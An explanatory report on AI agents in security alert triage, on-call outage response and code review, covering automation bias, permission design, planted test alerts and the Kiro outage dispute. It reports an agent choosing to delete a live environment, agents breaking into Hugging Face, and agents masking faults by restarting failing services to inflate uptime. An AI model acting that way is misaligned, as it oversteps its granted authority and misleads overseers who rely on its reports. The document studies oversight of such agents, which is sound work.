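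Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones. The researchers did much better with a system called AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than the earlier designs required. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated only about a dozen harmless ones. It did nearly as well with a small open-weight model, so how the work was organised seems to have mattered more than model size. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, and a quieter intruder might be harder to catch.

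Field data show the drawback of requiring a triage system to catch every threat. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used alerts from a large company's working SOC. Their system rewrites an agent's written instructions until it catches every threat in a set of past alerts, and only then tries to close more harmless ones. If no version catches every threat, the alerts go to people. The researchers then tested the instructions on later alerts. The counts in this table are calculated from their published averages.

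| Type of alert | Threats missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0 of 66 | about 34% |
| Suspicious programs on a machine | about 12 of 60 | about 76% |
| Stolen login credentials | 0 of 19 | about 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 0 of 5 | about 98% |

On phishing, a rival method that traded off the two goals closed about 63% of the harmless alerts but missed about 10 of the 66 threats. A SOC manager choosing between them is deciding how many missed attacks to accept for a shorter queue. The second row is also a warning, because the agent had caught every threat of that type in the earlier set. The labels came from the analysts' daily decisions, so any attack they wrongly dismissed counted as harmless.

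Analysts seem wary of handing verdicts over to AI. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a study of 45 analysts in one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common use, at 31%, was to understand commands. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports on interviews and other qualitative work with 25 practitioners. Most valued language models for routine tasks such as reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection. Their worry had shifted from false alarms to attacks people would miss by relying on the model.

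### One attack among 8,983 closed alerts

A hypothetical SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real. The agent catches 95% of the real ones and closes 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Real | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated to an analyst | 19 | 998 | 1,017 |
| Closed by the agent | 1 | 8,982 | 8,983 |

The agent has cut the queue by almost nine tenths, and 99.99% of its closures are right. To learn about the other 0.01%, the SOC manager has analysts check 200 randomly chosen closures each day. With 8,983 closures to choose from, they have about a 2% chance of checking the one that hides the missed attack. If the agent misses one attack every day, the analysts have about an even chance of finding none of the 30 missed in a month. At a minute per alert, a month of these checks takes 100 hours.

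A month of random checks that finds no problems is weak evidence that the agent is safe, though such checks would probably reveal whether it was missing large numbers of attacks.

A SOC can also plant test alerts, much as a laboratory can plant misconduct to test its monitors. If it planted ten a day for a month, an agent that caught 95% of them would miss about 15 of the 300, and the manager could estimate its true detection rate for attacks of that kind at between roughly 92% and 97%. If a software update cut the rate to 80%, the agent would miss about 14 of the 70 alerts planted each week instead of three or four.

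The people who tune the agent should not know which alerts are planted, but responders need a quick way to check whether an alert is planted before they disconnect a working server. Some planted alerts should reach analysts with a false "harmless" verdict attached, to test the analysts as well as the agent.

Weighting the sample by risk makes better use of the same 200 checks. Tsegai and colleagues' results suggest that an investigation that found no records is one warning sign. About 35% of the missed attacks in their results had this sign, compared with roughly a fifth of the correctly closed alerts. Using all 200 checks on alerts closed after such investigations would raise the daily chance of finding the missed attack from 2% to only about 4%.

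Combining several warning signs, such as an administrator's account, a low confidence level and a rule that rarely fires, could help much more. Suppose these signs pick out 500 closures, and the missed attack is among them 60% of the time. If analysts check 150 of the 500 and 50 of the rest, their chance of finding it is about 18%. Checking the 50 others is still worthwhile, because otherwise nobody would learn if the warning signs were wrong.

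Checks like these happen after the agent has closed the alert. Chen and colleagues treat a single missed threat in a sample as enough reason to rebuild the agent's instructions. That rule is sensible, but by then the intruder may have been inside the network for days.

### Limits set before the agent decides

A SOC can also decide in advance which alerts the agent may not close. Canale (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure. On its own, a language model removed about 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also missed 31% to 44% of the attacks entirely, closing every alert that belonged to them. At those rates, the invented SOC would miss six to nine of its 20 daily attacks instead of one.

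Canale then added a fixed policy that ran before the model. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it was at least 90% confident. With Gemini 4 as the model, the policy sent about 80% of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's output. The model dismissed none of the 25 remaining attacks in the first three simulated runs, but it dismissed four attacks in three new runs.

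The policy depends on the risk score, which is weakest on unfamiliar attacks. The whole system found 61% of attacks in the first runs, but only 17% when the attacks were of types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. Still, a fixed policy makes accountability easier, because someone wrote down the threshold and can be asked to explain it, while nobody can explain the model's judgement in a particular case in the same way.

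Mohsin and colleagues extend the idea to a whole SOC. They propose five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous. The level for each task depends on how complex and critical it is and how much reason people have to trust the system with it. An agent might summarise any incident on its own but need an analyst's approval to isolate a payroll server. They illustrate the scheme with an AI assistant in a simulated SOC. This shows that the scheme can be built, but it isn't a controlled test of whether graded autonomy prevents more harm than using a single level for every task.

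### The human approver

People who review an agent's decisions may not catch its mistakes, because they tend to accept what an automated aid decides. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and were studying it long before language models existed. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the aid's bad advice.

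*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight tasks, some with an aid that announced events and some without. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice in 3.92 of six cases, although they knew that their other instruments were always right. Yet they performed better overall, because the aid was usually correct. Automation bias is hard to remove because relying on the aid usually helps.

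The closest evidence from SOC work is a Microsoft trial of its phishing agent, an earlier form of the triage agent described above. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to sort 25 emails with or without the agent's help. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced errors by attaching false verdicts with plausible explanations. Analysts who saw a malicious email marked harmless missed it 46% of the time, while analysts without the agent missed the same kind of email 17% of the time.

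Analysts who saw the agent's correct verdicts recognised 86% of the harmless emails, compared with 65% for the control group. Over a queue of 25 emails, this works out at about four fewer false alarms and 0.3 more missed attacks. Bono paid participants partly by a score that gave four points for spotting a malicious email and one for a harmless one. Under that scoring, deferring to the agent was the better strategy. A company for which one missed attack is far worse than a few false alarms should want its analysts to defer less.

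Bono concludes instead that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent has judged harmless, because they mostly agree with it. Microsoft's product works this way. But the analysts caught 54% of the agent's wrong "harmless" verdicts, and they would catch none if the agent closed those emails automatically. The time saved may justify missing them, particularly if the agent rarely errs. Bono's headline result, that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assumes both automatic closure and an agent that makes no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and more malicious email, the gain was about threefold.

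Whether accountability makes people check more carefully seems to depend on what they have to account for. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had people do simulated flight tasks and told some they would have to justify their performance. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Making people answer for their response times or how well they tracked a moving target did not reduce these errors.

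SOC managers often judge analysts on how fast they clear the queue. The tools encourage this. Microsoft's listed performance measures for its agent include daily activity and mean time to triage, but not the share of attacks it missed. A manager who wants careful approval would do better to review some decisions with the analyst each week and ask what evidence supported them.

It is unclear how well the finding applies to professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a related experiment in which telling airline pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but careful pilots may be more inclined to feel that way. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, adds that the researcher was present as an authority figure in earlier experiments,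 and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. An analyst on a night shift has no such figure in the room and does the job for years.

The case for human approval is that analysts know things the logs omit, such as which manager is travelling, and catch some errors even when the agent argues for the wrong answer. Approval also gives a board a person to question. The objection is that approval becomes a formality when analysts have to give it at machine speed. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that a system can raise output in the short term while weakening the vigilance that human review depends on.

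In the invented SOC, the objection holds if people must approve everything. Three analysts on eight-hour shifts would have under nine seconds for each of the 10,000 alerts. Even if they saw only the 1,017 that the agent escalates, they would have 85 seconds for each, and CrowdStrike estimates that an alert needs five minutes. Requiring approval only for actions such as isolating a server or disabling an account might produce 30 requests a day, and one analyst could spend 15 minutes on each. Fixed limits, planted alerts and weighted samples would then be the checks on the alerts the agent closes. This uses analysts' time better than having them sign off every verdict, and an analyst who had 15 minutes and the power to refuse can fairly be asked to explain the decision.

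When malware is spreading too fast to wait 15 minutes, a company may reasonably let the agent isolate ordinary laptops at once and have an analyst review the action afterwards, because wrongly cutting off a laptop for an hour is only a nuisance. That reasoning doesn't extend to a payroll server, since cutting it off on payday could leave thousands of people unpaid.

### Customer, provider and vendor

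Many companies pay a managed security provider to run some or all of their SOC, and the provider may use an AI agent from a third company. A missed attack then involves three organisations, each with part of the evidence. The agent's vendor knows how the model changed, the provider knows who was on shift, and the customer knows which systems mattered.

According to the product manuals, customers make most of the decisions. Microsoft's customers choose the alert types and the agent's permissions, and Microsoft tells them that the people overseeing the agent should have at least the same permissions. If a provider oversees the agent, the customer has to grant the provider these permissions so that it can see everything the agent saw.

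The contract, rather than any manual, determines who pays for a breach. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at a multiple of the fees. Suppose a payroll company pays $80,000 a year for its agent, the cap is one year's fees, and a breach costs $2 million. Even if the vendor is plainly at fault, the payroll company bears $1.92 million of the loss. The cap also weakens the vendor's incentive to find rare misses, so the customer has reason to ask for test results as well as compensation.

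NIST advises that a contract should define a provider's authority to act, but this is only part of what is needed when the provider uses an AI agent. A workable division of responsibility might look like this.

| Matter | Who decides or acts | What the contract should specify |
|---|---|---|
| Which alerts the agent may close | Customer, advised by the provider | Who approves a change, and where the reasons are kept |
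| Checks on closed alerts | Provider | How many, how chosen, and what miss rate suspends automatic closing |
| Planted alerts | Customer or an independent tester | That the provider's analysts do not know which they are |
| Isolating a machine | Provider, except for listed critical systems | Whom to call, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Updates to the model | Vendor | Notice, and time to repeat the planted tests |
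| Records | Vendor and provider, with copies for the customer | How long they last, and access during a dispute |

The row on isolating a machine is the one most likely to matter at night. If the contract requires the customer's consent to isolate a server and the customer's only contact is asleep, the provider can see an attack and let it continue without breaching the contract.

A regulated company usually keeps its legal duties when it hires a provider, so its board still needs someone in-house who understands the agent's settings. Otherwise the head of security can only tell a regulator that the provider was in charge, while the provider points to the thresholds the customer approved.

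## AI agents in outages and on-call work

When a company's software breaks at night, an alert pages the engineer on call. The engineer acknowledges the page, works out what has gone wrong and changes the live system, for instance by restarting a program, adding servers or undoing the latest update. The job resembles security triage until that last step. A triage agent's mistake can leave an attack running, but because an on-call agent changes the live system, its mistake can cause a new outage.

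Much on-call work consists of checking false alarms. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Boris Tane, 2026) describes an engineer who leaves dinner, opens four dashboards, compares the times of recent releases and concludes that nothing much is wrong. According to LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026), Google's reliability teams try to limit on-call duty to 25% of an engineer's time to prevent burnout.

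Anthropic has made Claude the first responder when its automated system for building, testing and releasing code fails. *Claude on call* explains that Claude reads every relevant alert and applies written criteria to decide whether to page an engineer or wait until morning. One criterion might be an error rate above 2% for more than five minutes. Claude also studies a new service's first few days of data and suggests changes to the criteria. Because Claude helps set the criteria it applies, the service's owners ought to approve each change.

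Paging systems usually call a second person if the first does not acknowledge an alert within a few minutes. If an agent can acknowledge the alert, the calls may stop while everyone is asleep, and colleagues may believe a person has taken charge. TianPan.co's *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026) proposes sending a short-lived digital token to the phone of whoever is on shift, and letting only someone with that token take ownership of an incident. An agent could still report that it had seen the alert.

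### What the agents may change

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft both sell agents that investigate outages in customers' systems and propose repairs. AWS used to advise customers to give its DevOps Agent read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026, AWS gave the agent the ability to make changes.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, describes how an AWS agent is allowed to make changes. The customer creates a role whose permissions limit what the agent can ever do. AWS's ready-made role is broad and excludes little besides managing accounts, identities and credentials. An operator has to approve each change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for that operation alone. The agent is also limited to a list of actions that AWS supports. It will not delete servers, storage or database tables even if the operator approves,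 so people have to do that with their own credentials.

Takayama staged two faults, and the agent proposed a suitable repair for each. It could not restore a firewall rule whose deletion had cut off a database, because AWS did not support that action. It restored a missing network route after Takayama approved the change, and the application recovered.

Microsoft says its Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, within the limits of its permissions. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a Reader level, at which the agent has to ask for temporary access before it changes anything, and a Privileged level with full operational access. A separate setting controls whether the agent asks a person before acting. In Review mode it proposes an action and waits, and in Autonomous mode it acts and then reports what it did.

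Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents in production, meaning live systems. The agent as a whole defaults to Review, but incident response plans default to Autonomous. A customer who accepts the plan default for a production system therefore runs it in Autonomous mode, against Microsoft's advice. If the agent then restarts the wrong server, Microsoft can point to its advice and the customer can point to the default. Even in Review mode, the agent needs approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure, so it may send emails or post messages without asking.

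Only an administrator of the agent can approve its actions. Microsoft suggests reserving that role for managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders, while first responders can request actions but not approve them. A first responder working at night may therefore have to wake someone up to get approval. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an administrator, so a small company could end up with a single approver whom nobody deliberately chose.

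Microsoft advises watching the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching the actions that people consistently approve to Autonomous. A trial this short can miss failures. If the payroll company approves 20 restarts and all of them work, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (0.86^20 is about 0.05), and a rare fault may not occur at all in four weeks.

### Measuring diagnosis and repair

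On-call agents are hard to score on real outages because, as Beckett points out, engineers dispute the root cause, often without ever fully agreeing, and write it up days later. He suggests training and testing agents on simulated systems, where the correct diagnosis and the effect of every action are known exactly. He acknowledges that a simplified simulation leaves out whole classes of failure.

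Vendors can also test agents by replaying old incidents. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026), Yildiz describes recording live investigations and running new model versions on them. Replays test diagnosis reasonably well but repair less well, because a recording cannot show what would have happened if the agent had restarted a different server.

Tane suggests a trial that any team can run. The team gives an agent read access, assigns it the team's noisiest alert, the one everyone dismisses without reading, and has it post a verdict before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often engineers reached a conclusion that the agent had not. Almost any agent would do well in this trial. If the alert is nearly always false, an agent that always answers "nothing wrong" will nearly always agree with the engineers. Engineers who have already read the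 verdict are also likely to go along with it, as the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial did. A fairer trial would hide the agent's verdict until the engineer had reached one and include alerts from past outages.

### The Kiro dispute

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon uses and sells, had caused an AWS outage the previous December. Amazon published a rebuttal almost immediately, giving its account in full. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* covers both accounts.

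| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A system that customers use | One service, Cost Explorer, in one region, and no customer enquiries |
| What Kiro did | Chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | The published reply does not mention a deletion |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervening | A misconfigured role, which is user error |
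| Other cases | A second disruption involving AI tools | A second event, but outside AWS |

Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Both include a disruption in December and access that was too broad. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", so Amazon also accepts that an AI tool played some part. The newspaper's figure of 13 hours came from four anonymous sources. Amazon seems right that the damage was small, because Cost Explorer only helps customers track their spending.

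If Amazon is right about the role, Kiro acted within its permissions, and a narrower role would have prevented the outage. But the permissions only made the deletion possible. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro itself chose to delete a live environment.

Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It could, but an engineer might hold an overly broad role for years without deleting a live environment. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To show that they aren't, it would have to compare incidents per change for agents and for people, ideally among changes of similar difficulty.

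The phrase "user error" also doesn't identify the user. The engineer running Kiro had broader permissions than expected, but someone else may have granted them. According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that the tool had its operator's permissions and needed no second approval. Letting an agent inherit all of its operator's permissions is a design choice, and whoever made it should have to explain it. By contrast, AWS's own DevOps Agent now gets credentials for one operation at a time and cannot delete anything.

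PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless users configure it differently. So either someone approved the deletion or someone had turned off the authorisation requests. If an engineer read "delete and recreate the environment" and clicked yes, "user error" is a fair description of at least part of what happened. If a team had turned off the requests to save time, the more important decision came earlier, perhaps from someone more senior. Amazon did not specify in its reply which of these happened.

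Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders also set a weekly-use goal of 80% for these tools and tracked engineers' adoption closely. Anyone who sets such a goal ought to check first whether engineers' roles are narrow enough for an agent to inherit, and a board could reasonably ask whether anyone did. Setting the goal doesn't make the leaders responsible for one bad deletion.

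Amazon made the agent, employed the engineer and ran the permission system, so it had to answer for the outage whichever of them was at fault. The "user error" label matters more to Amazon's customers. If the payroll company bought Kiro and had the same kind of outage, that label would probably leave the payroll company to cover the losses.

Amazon reviews its incidents, regardless of their effect on customers, through an internal process called Correction of Error. Outsiders have had to rely on company statements and accounts from unnamed employees. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, collects press reports, blog posts and Amazon's reply. Amazon could settle most of the dispute by publishing what Kiro proposed, whether anyone approved it and who had granted the role.

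### Amazon's approval rules

After the December disruption, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. A reviewer would probably have noticed an overly broad role, but might not catch a bad repair by an agent with appropriate access. Amazon's statement doesn't make clear whether the rule covers access for agents, a question raised in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*.

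A second dispute, in March 2026, concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents in a week, including six hours when shoppers could not check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts what the Financial Times and CNBC found in internal documents. One document initially named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical parts of the shop.

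Amazon objected that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let one team's error spread too far. "Unrelated" seems too strong for an error that began with an AI tool's advice. Amazon has a point about the systems, though, because better limits would have reduced the damage no matter who made the mistake.

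The deletion from the document may have been an honest correction, if its writers learned that AI had played little part. Outsiders can't tell without a recorded reason, and they know about the earlier wording only because journalists saw it.

Press reports also described a rule that senior engineers had to sign off AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon denies requiring this and says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. But The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites internal documents about a temporary reset for roughly 335 critical retail systems. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before release. The denial and the reset are compatible if the reset applied to every change to those systems, with or without AI. Such a rule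 would be easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted changes only, because nobody would have to work out how much of a change an AI tool had written.

### Should an agent be the first responder?

Tane thinks agents should take the first call for every alert. He argues that on-call work is shaped by the scarcity of human attention. Companies set alert thresholds high to avoid waking people, so they ignore weak signs of trouble, such as responses that have become 3% slower. Meanwhile, agents write most new code, and teams can now release it only as fast as people can work out what broke. If an agent can investigate at almost no cost, a company can check thousands of signals instead of fifty. The agent would fix what it could, usually by proposing a code change with supporting evidence, and page an engineer only for new problems. Tane has a commercial interest in this idea, since he is building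 a company called Polylane on it.

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who specialises in reliability, replied the next day in Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He sees on-call work as a form of control, like a thermostat regulating a room's temperature, and an on-call agent as a very complex controller. He grants that this complexity is useful because, under Ashby's Law from cybernetics, a controller must be more complex to handle more situations. But complexity also makes the controller harder for people to understand, which matters most in situations the controller cannot handle. He expects better models to be harder to predict, and cites the agents that broke into Hugging Face as an example of software pursuing a goal in a way no reasonable colleague would.

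Hochstein expects agents to repair many incidents successfully. He fears that an agent will one day try to repair a fault it does not understand, make it worse and try again. People would join late and have to work out both the original fault and the effects of the failed repairs, perhaps while the agent kept making changes. He offers this as a prediction and reports no case of it. The December disruption is similar in one respect, because the newspaper's sources say engineers had let the agent resolve an issue and its repair caused the outage. But the sources do not describe an agent answering a page or repeatedly making things worse.

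The two mainly disagree about whether an agent will recognise an unfamiliar fault before it acts. Tane's plan requires it to, because the agent pages a person only when it detects that a fault is beyond its ability. The triage agents that treated an empty search result as a sign of safety give reason to doubt that it will, although they ran on a 2025 model.

Simpler automation can fail in the same way. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the GCP europe-west2-b outage* describes a failure at a Google Cloud data centre in October 2026. Engineers had taken one of two power feeds out of service for maintenance when a cable fault cut the other. Sensors still showed good voltage, so the emergency generators stayed off while the backup batteries ran down. The case involved no AI agent. It also gives Tane some support, because a controller that could compare the voltage with the state of the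 batteries might have detected the contradiction.

People's repairs can also fail. A reader of Hochstein's post mentioned Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. While trying to stop the losses, its staff removed new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. The reader wondered whether a fast agent could recover from failures that people could not, and whether the remaining failures would then be more harmful.

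Both men could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has 100 outages a year and engineers take 45 minutes to fix each one, or 4,500 minutes in total. An agent fixes 90 of them in five minutes each. In eight more, it spends ten minutes before handing over to an engineer, who needs the usual 45. These 98 outages take 890 minutes. In the last two, the agent makes matters worse. Even if each of those lasts 13 hours, the yearly total is 2,450 minutes, a little over half of what it was. Tane's approach shortens the average outage, but that doesn't help the payroll company much if one of the 13-hour outages falls on payday.

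A company can keep most of the benefit by limiting what the agent may do after a failed repair. It could let the agent make one reversible change, such as undoing the latest update, and have the system page a person if the fault persists. When someone takes over the incident, the system should also suspend the agent's permission to make changes, so that it can't interfere with their work. The company should also count repeated repairs, because, as another reader warned, agents may hide problems by restarting services that keep failing, which improves the uptime figures while the cause remains.

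### Blameless review when the actor was an agent

Many technology companies hold a blameless review, or post-mortem, after an outage. People describe what they did and what they knew at the time. The company does not punish them for honest mistakes, because engineers who expect punishment leave things out, often the things the company most needs to learn. daily.dev's *Failure as a means to build resilient software systems*, a summary of an interview with Hochstein, describes these reviews as based on the assumption that people acted rationally. If an engineer deleted the wrong server, reviewers ask why that looked sensible, and may find that two servers had nearly the same name.

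An engineer in a blameless review is still accountable in Bovens's sense, because they have to explain and justify the decision to colleagues who can question it. The company gives up personal punishment in return for a fuller account. Other consequences remain possible, such as taking away a permission or delaying a product. The promise not to punish should not cover malice or recklessness.

A company can get an agent's records without promising not to punish it, because an agent has no job to lose. AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* describes a journal of the agent's reasoning steps, its actions and the data it consulted, which AWS says is immutable. A promise not to punish still matters for the people who chose Autonomous mode, wrote the instructions or may have clicked Approve without reading. If they fear punishment, they may be tempted to blame the agent, and reviewers who accept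 that explanation will learn very little.

Reviewers need to be more careful about assuming a rational actor when the actor is an agent. An agent may have had a sensible reason for its choice, such as a misleading dashboard, or it may have chosen in a way that no engineer would. A reviewer who looks only for the kind of reason a person would have could fix the dashboard and leave the real problem in place. But reviewers can put an agent back in the same situation many times, which they can't do with a person. If it proposes deleting the environment in 40 of 100 reruns on a copy of the system, something in the instructions or the data is probably causing this. If it does so in one of 100, rewording the instructions may not help much, and a ban on deletions would be safer.

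A blameless review should go beyond "user error" and ask why the role was so broad, why the engineer trusted Kiro with it, and why one person's access was enough to remove a live environment. Amazon's internal review of the December disruption may well have gone beyond "user error", since the new peer-review rule is a change to the system rather than a reprimand.

Some of those questions concern managers, and the promise not to punish suits them less well. An engineer handling an outage at three in the morning has minutes to decide, while an executive who sets a usage target or approves Autonomous mode for a payroll system has weeks and can ask for test results first. It seems fair to protect the engineer's honest account but require the executive to defend the decision to a board that can impose consequences. The company would need to keep the two proceedings separate, as aviation does,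 or engineers would soon learn that what they say in the review can harm their bosses.

Agents may also come to write incident reviews. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, Hochstein expects reports written entirely by language models, and dreads them. An agent can usefully assemble the timeline, which is tedious work. But if the agent that made the failed repair also writes the explanation, it could easily repeat its mistaken diagnosis as the official cause. The engineers involved should at least write the part about what people knew and decided, because much of that isn't logged.

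## AI reviewers that approve code and agents' actions

Programmers usually submit a change for code review as a pull request, a set of proposed edits to the shared code. Amazon added human reviewers at this step after its outages. Many companies are adding AI models instead, and some now accept a model's approval in place of a person's. While an agent works, similar models approve or refuse its individual actions, such as deleting files or sending data to another server.

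### Comment, block or approve

If an AI reviewer can only comment, a person still decides whether to merge the change, and a lack of comments doesn't count as approval. If it can block a change, a false alarm holds up work until someone with the authority to override it does so, but a bug it misses still has to get past a person. If its approval is enough to merge the change, a missed bug can go live without anyone having read the code.

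Suppose an agent at the payroll company rewrites the overtime calculation so that it wrongly rounds hours down. If the AI reviewer only comments, the engineer who approved the change has to explain the mistake. If the AI's approval was enough, whoever decided that changes to people's pay could go live on that approval alone has to explain it.

Anthropic sells an AI reviewer that comments on code. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents each look for a different class of bug, and a further step tests their findings against how the code behaves. The product posts the remaining findings beside the relevant lines. Its overall result is always "neutral", so it never blocks a merge by itself. Customers can set up their own check that blocks merges based on the number of serious findings, but they then have to decide what happens when a review fails or the monthly budget runs out.

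### Findings and false alarms

Anthropic also uses the product on its own code, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the reviewer flagged issues in 84% of pull requests that changed over 1,000 lines, with 7.5 findings on average, and in 31% of those under 50 lines. The share of pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, though the true share is probably higher, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. None of these figures measures how many bugs the reviewer missed.

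OpenAI has an AI model review every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the model's comments. The other 47.3% is the closest thing to a published rate of humans overriding an AI reviewer, but it doesn't measure how often the humans were right.

Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. In their formula, a comment is worth posting if the time it is expected to save exceeds the time needed to check it plus the expected loss from a false alarm. Suppose the reviewer assigns a 30% probability to a bug that would take 120 minutes to fix later. Checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and the trust lost from a false alarm is equivalent to losing 50 minutes. The comment's expected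 value is 0.3 × 120 − 10 − 0.7 × 50 = −9 minutes, so the reviewer should not post it.

That is reasonable when a person will read the code anyway. But if no comment from the reviewer counts as approval, a change with a 30% chance of containing a bug goes live. A company should therefore retune a commenting reviewer and measure what it misses before letting it approve code.

### Merging on AI approval alone

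Several large organisations now merge AI-written code without a human reviewer, and Meta has published the most detail. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them, at a rate that reached 25,000 a day.

One source of these changes is an AI agent that follows runbooks, which are standard instructions for jobs such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and people seldom reversed or rejected them. A statistical model estimates the risk that each change will cause an incident. The change must rank in the safer half of all changes, or in the safest fifth if the runbook isn't on an approved list. A language model then reads the code. Its confidence must be at least 8 out of 10,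 and it must find no sign of risk. Changes that pass these and other automatic checks can go live without human review.

The 331,000 changes also include rewrites that follow fixed rules and some changes that people wrote, so the number that AI both wrote and approved is smaller. People still choose which runbooks to admit, and each part of Meta can set its own risk threshold. Someone can therefore be asked to defend the policy, even though nobody has vouched for the individual change.

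Meta's engineers reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. This comparison favors RADAR because it handles only low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% contain 40% of the harmful changes, so a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. RADAR's changes would look safe even if its AI reviewer contributed nothing. Meta could measure the reviewer's contribution by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers instead and comparing the results.

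Anthropic called approval "still a human call" when it launched its code review product. By July 2026 its own practice had changed, two members of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Human owners must approve changes to the core of the product, but Claude alone reviews many changes to its "outer layers". The team gradually removed human review from files where the AI reviewer seemed to be catching every issue. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a test set, so that later versions of the reviewer have to catch it.

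This approach is careful, but once people stop reading changes to a file, the team learns what the AI reviewer missed there mainly from bugs that cause trouble. Having people read a few of these changes, chosen at random, would preserve an independent check.

At least one team at OpenAI works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, people on the team may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing.

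### Whether human review can keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month.

| | Before | April 2026 |
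|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests earlier, there were later 310. People reviewed about 211 of these (68%), up from 89, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Much of the extra human review was also superficial, since the typical reviewer's approvals without comment doubled while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes.

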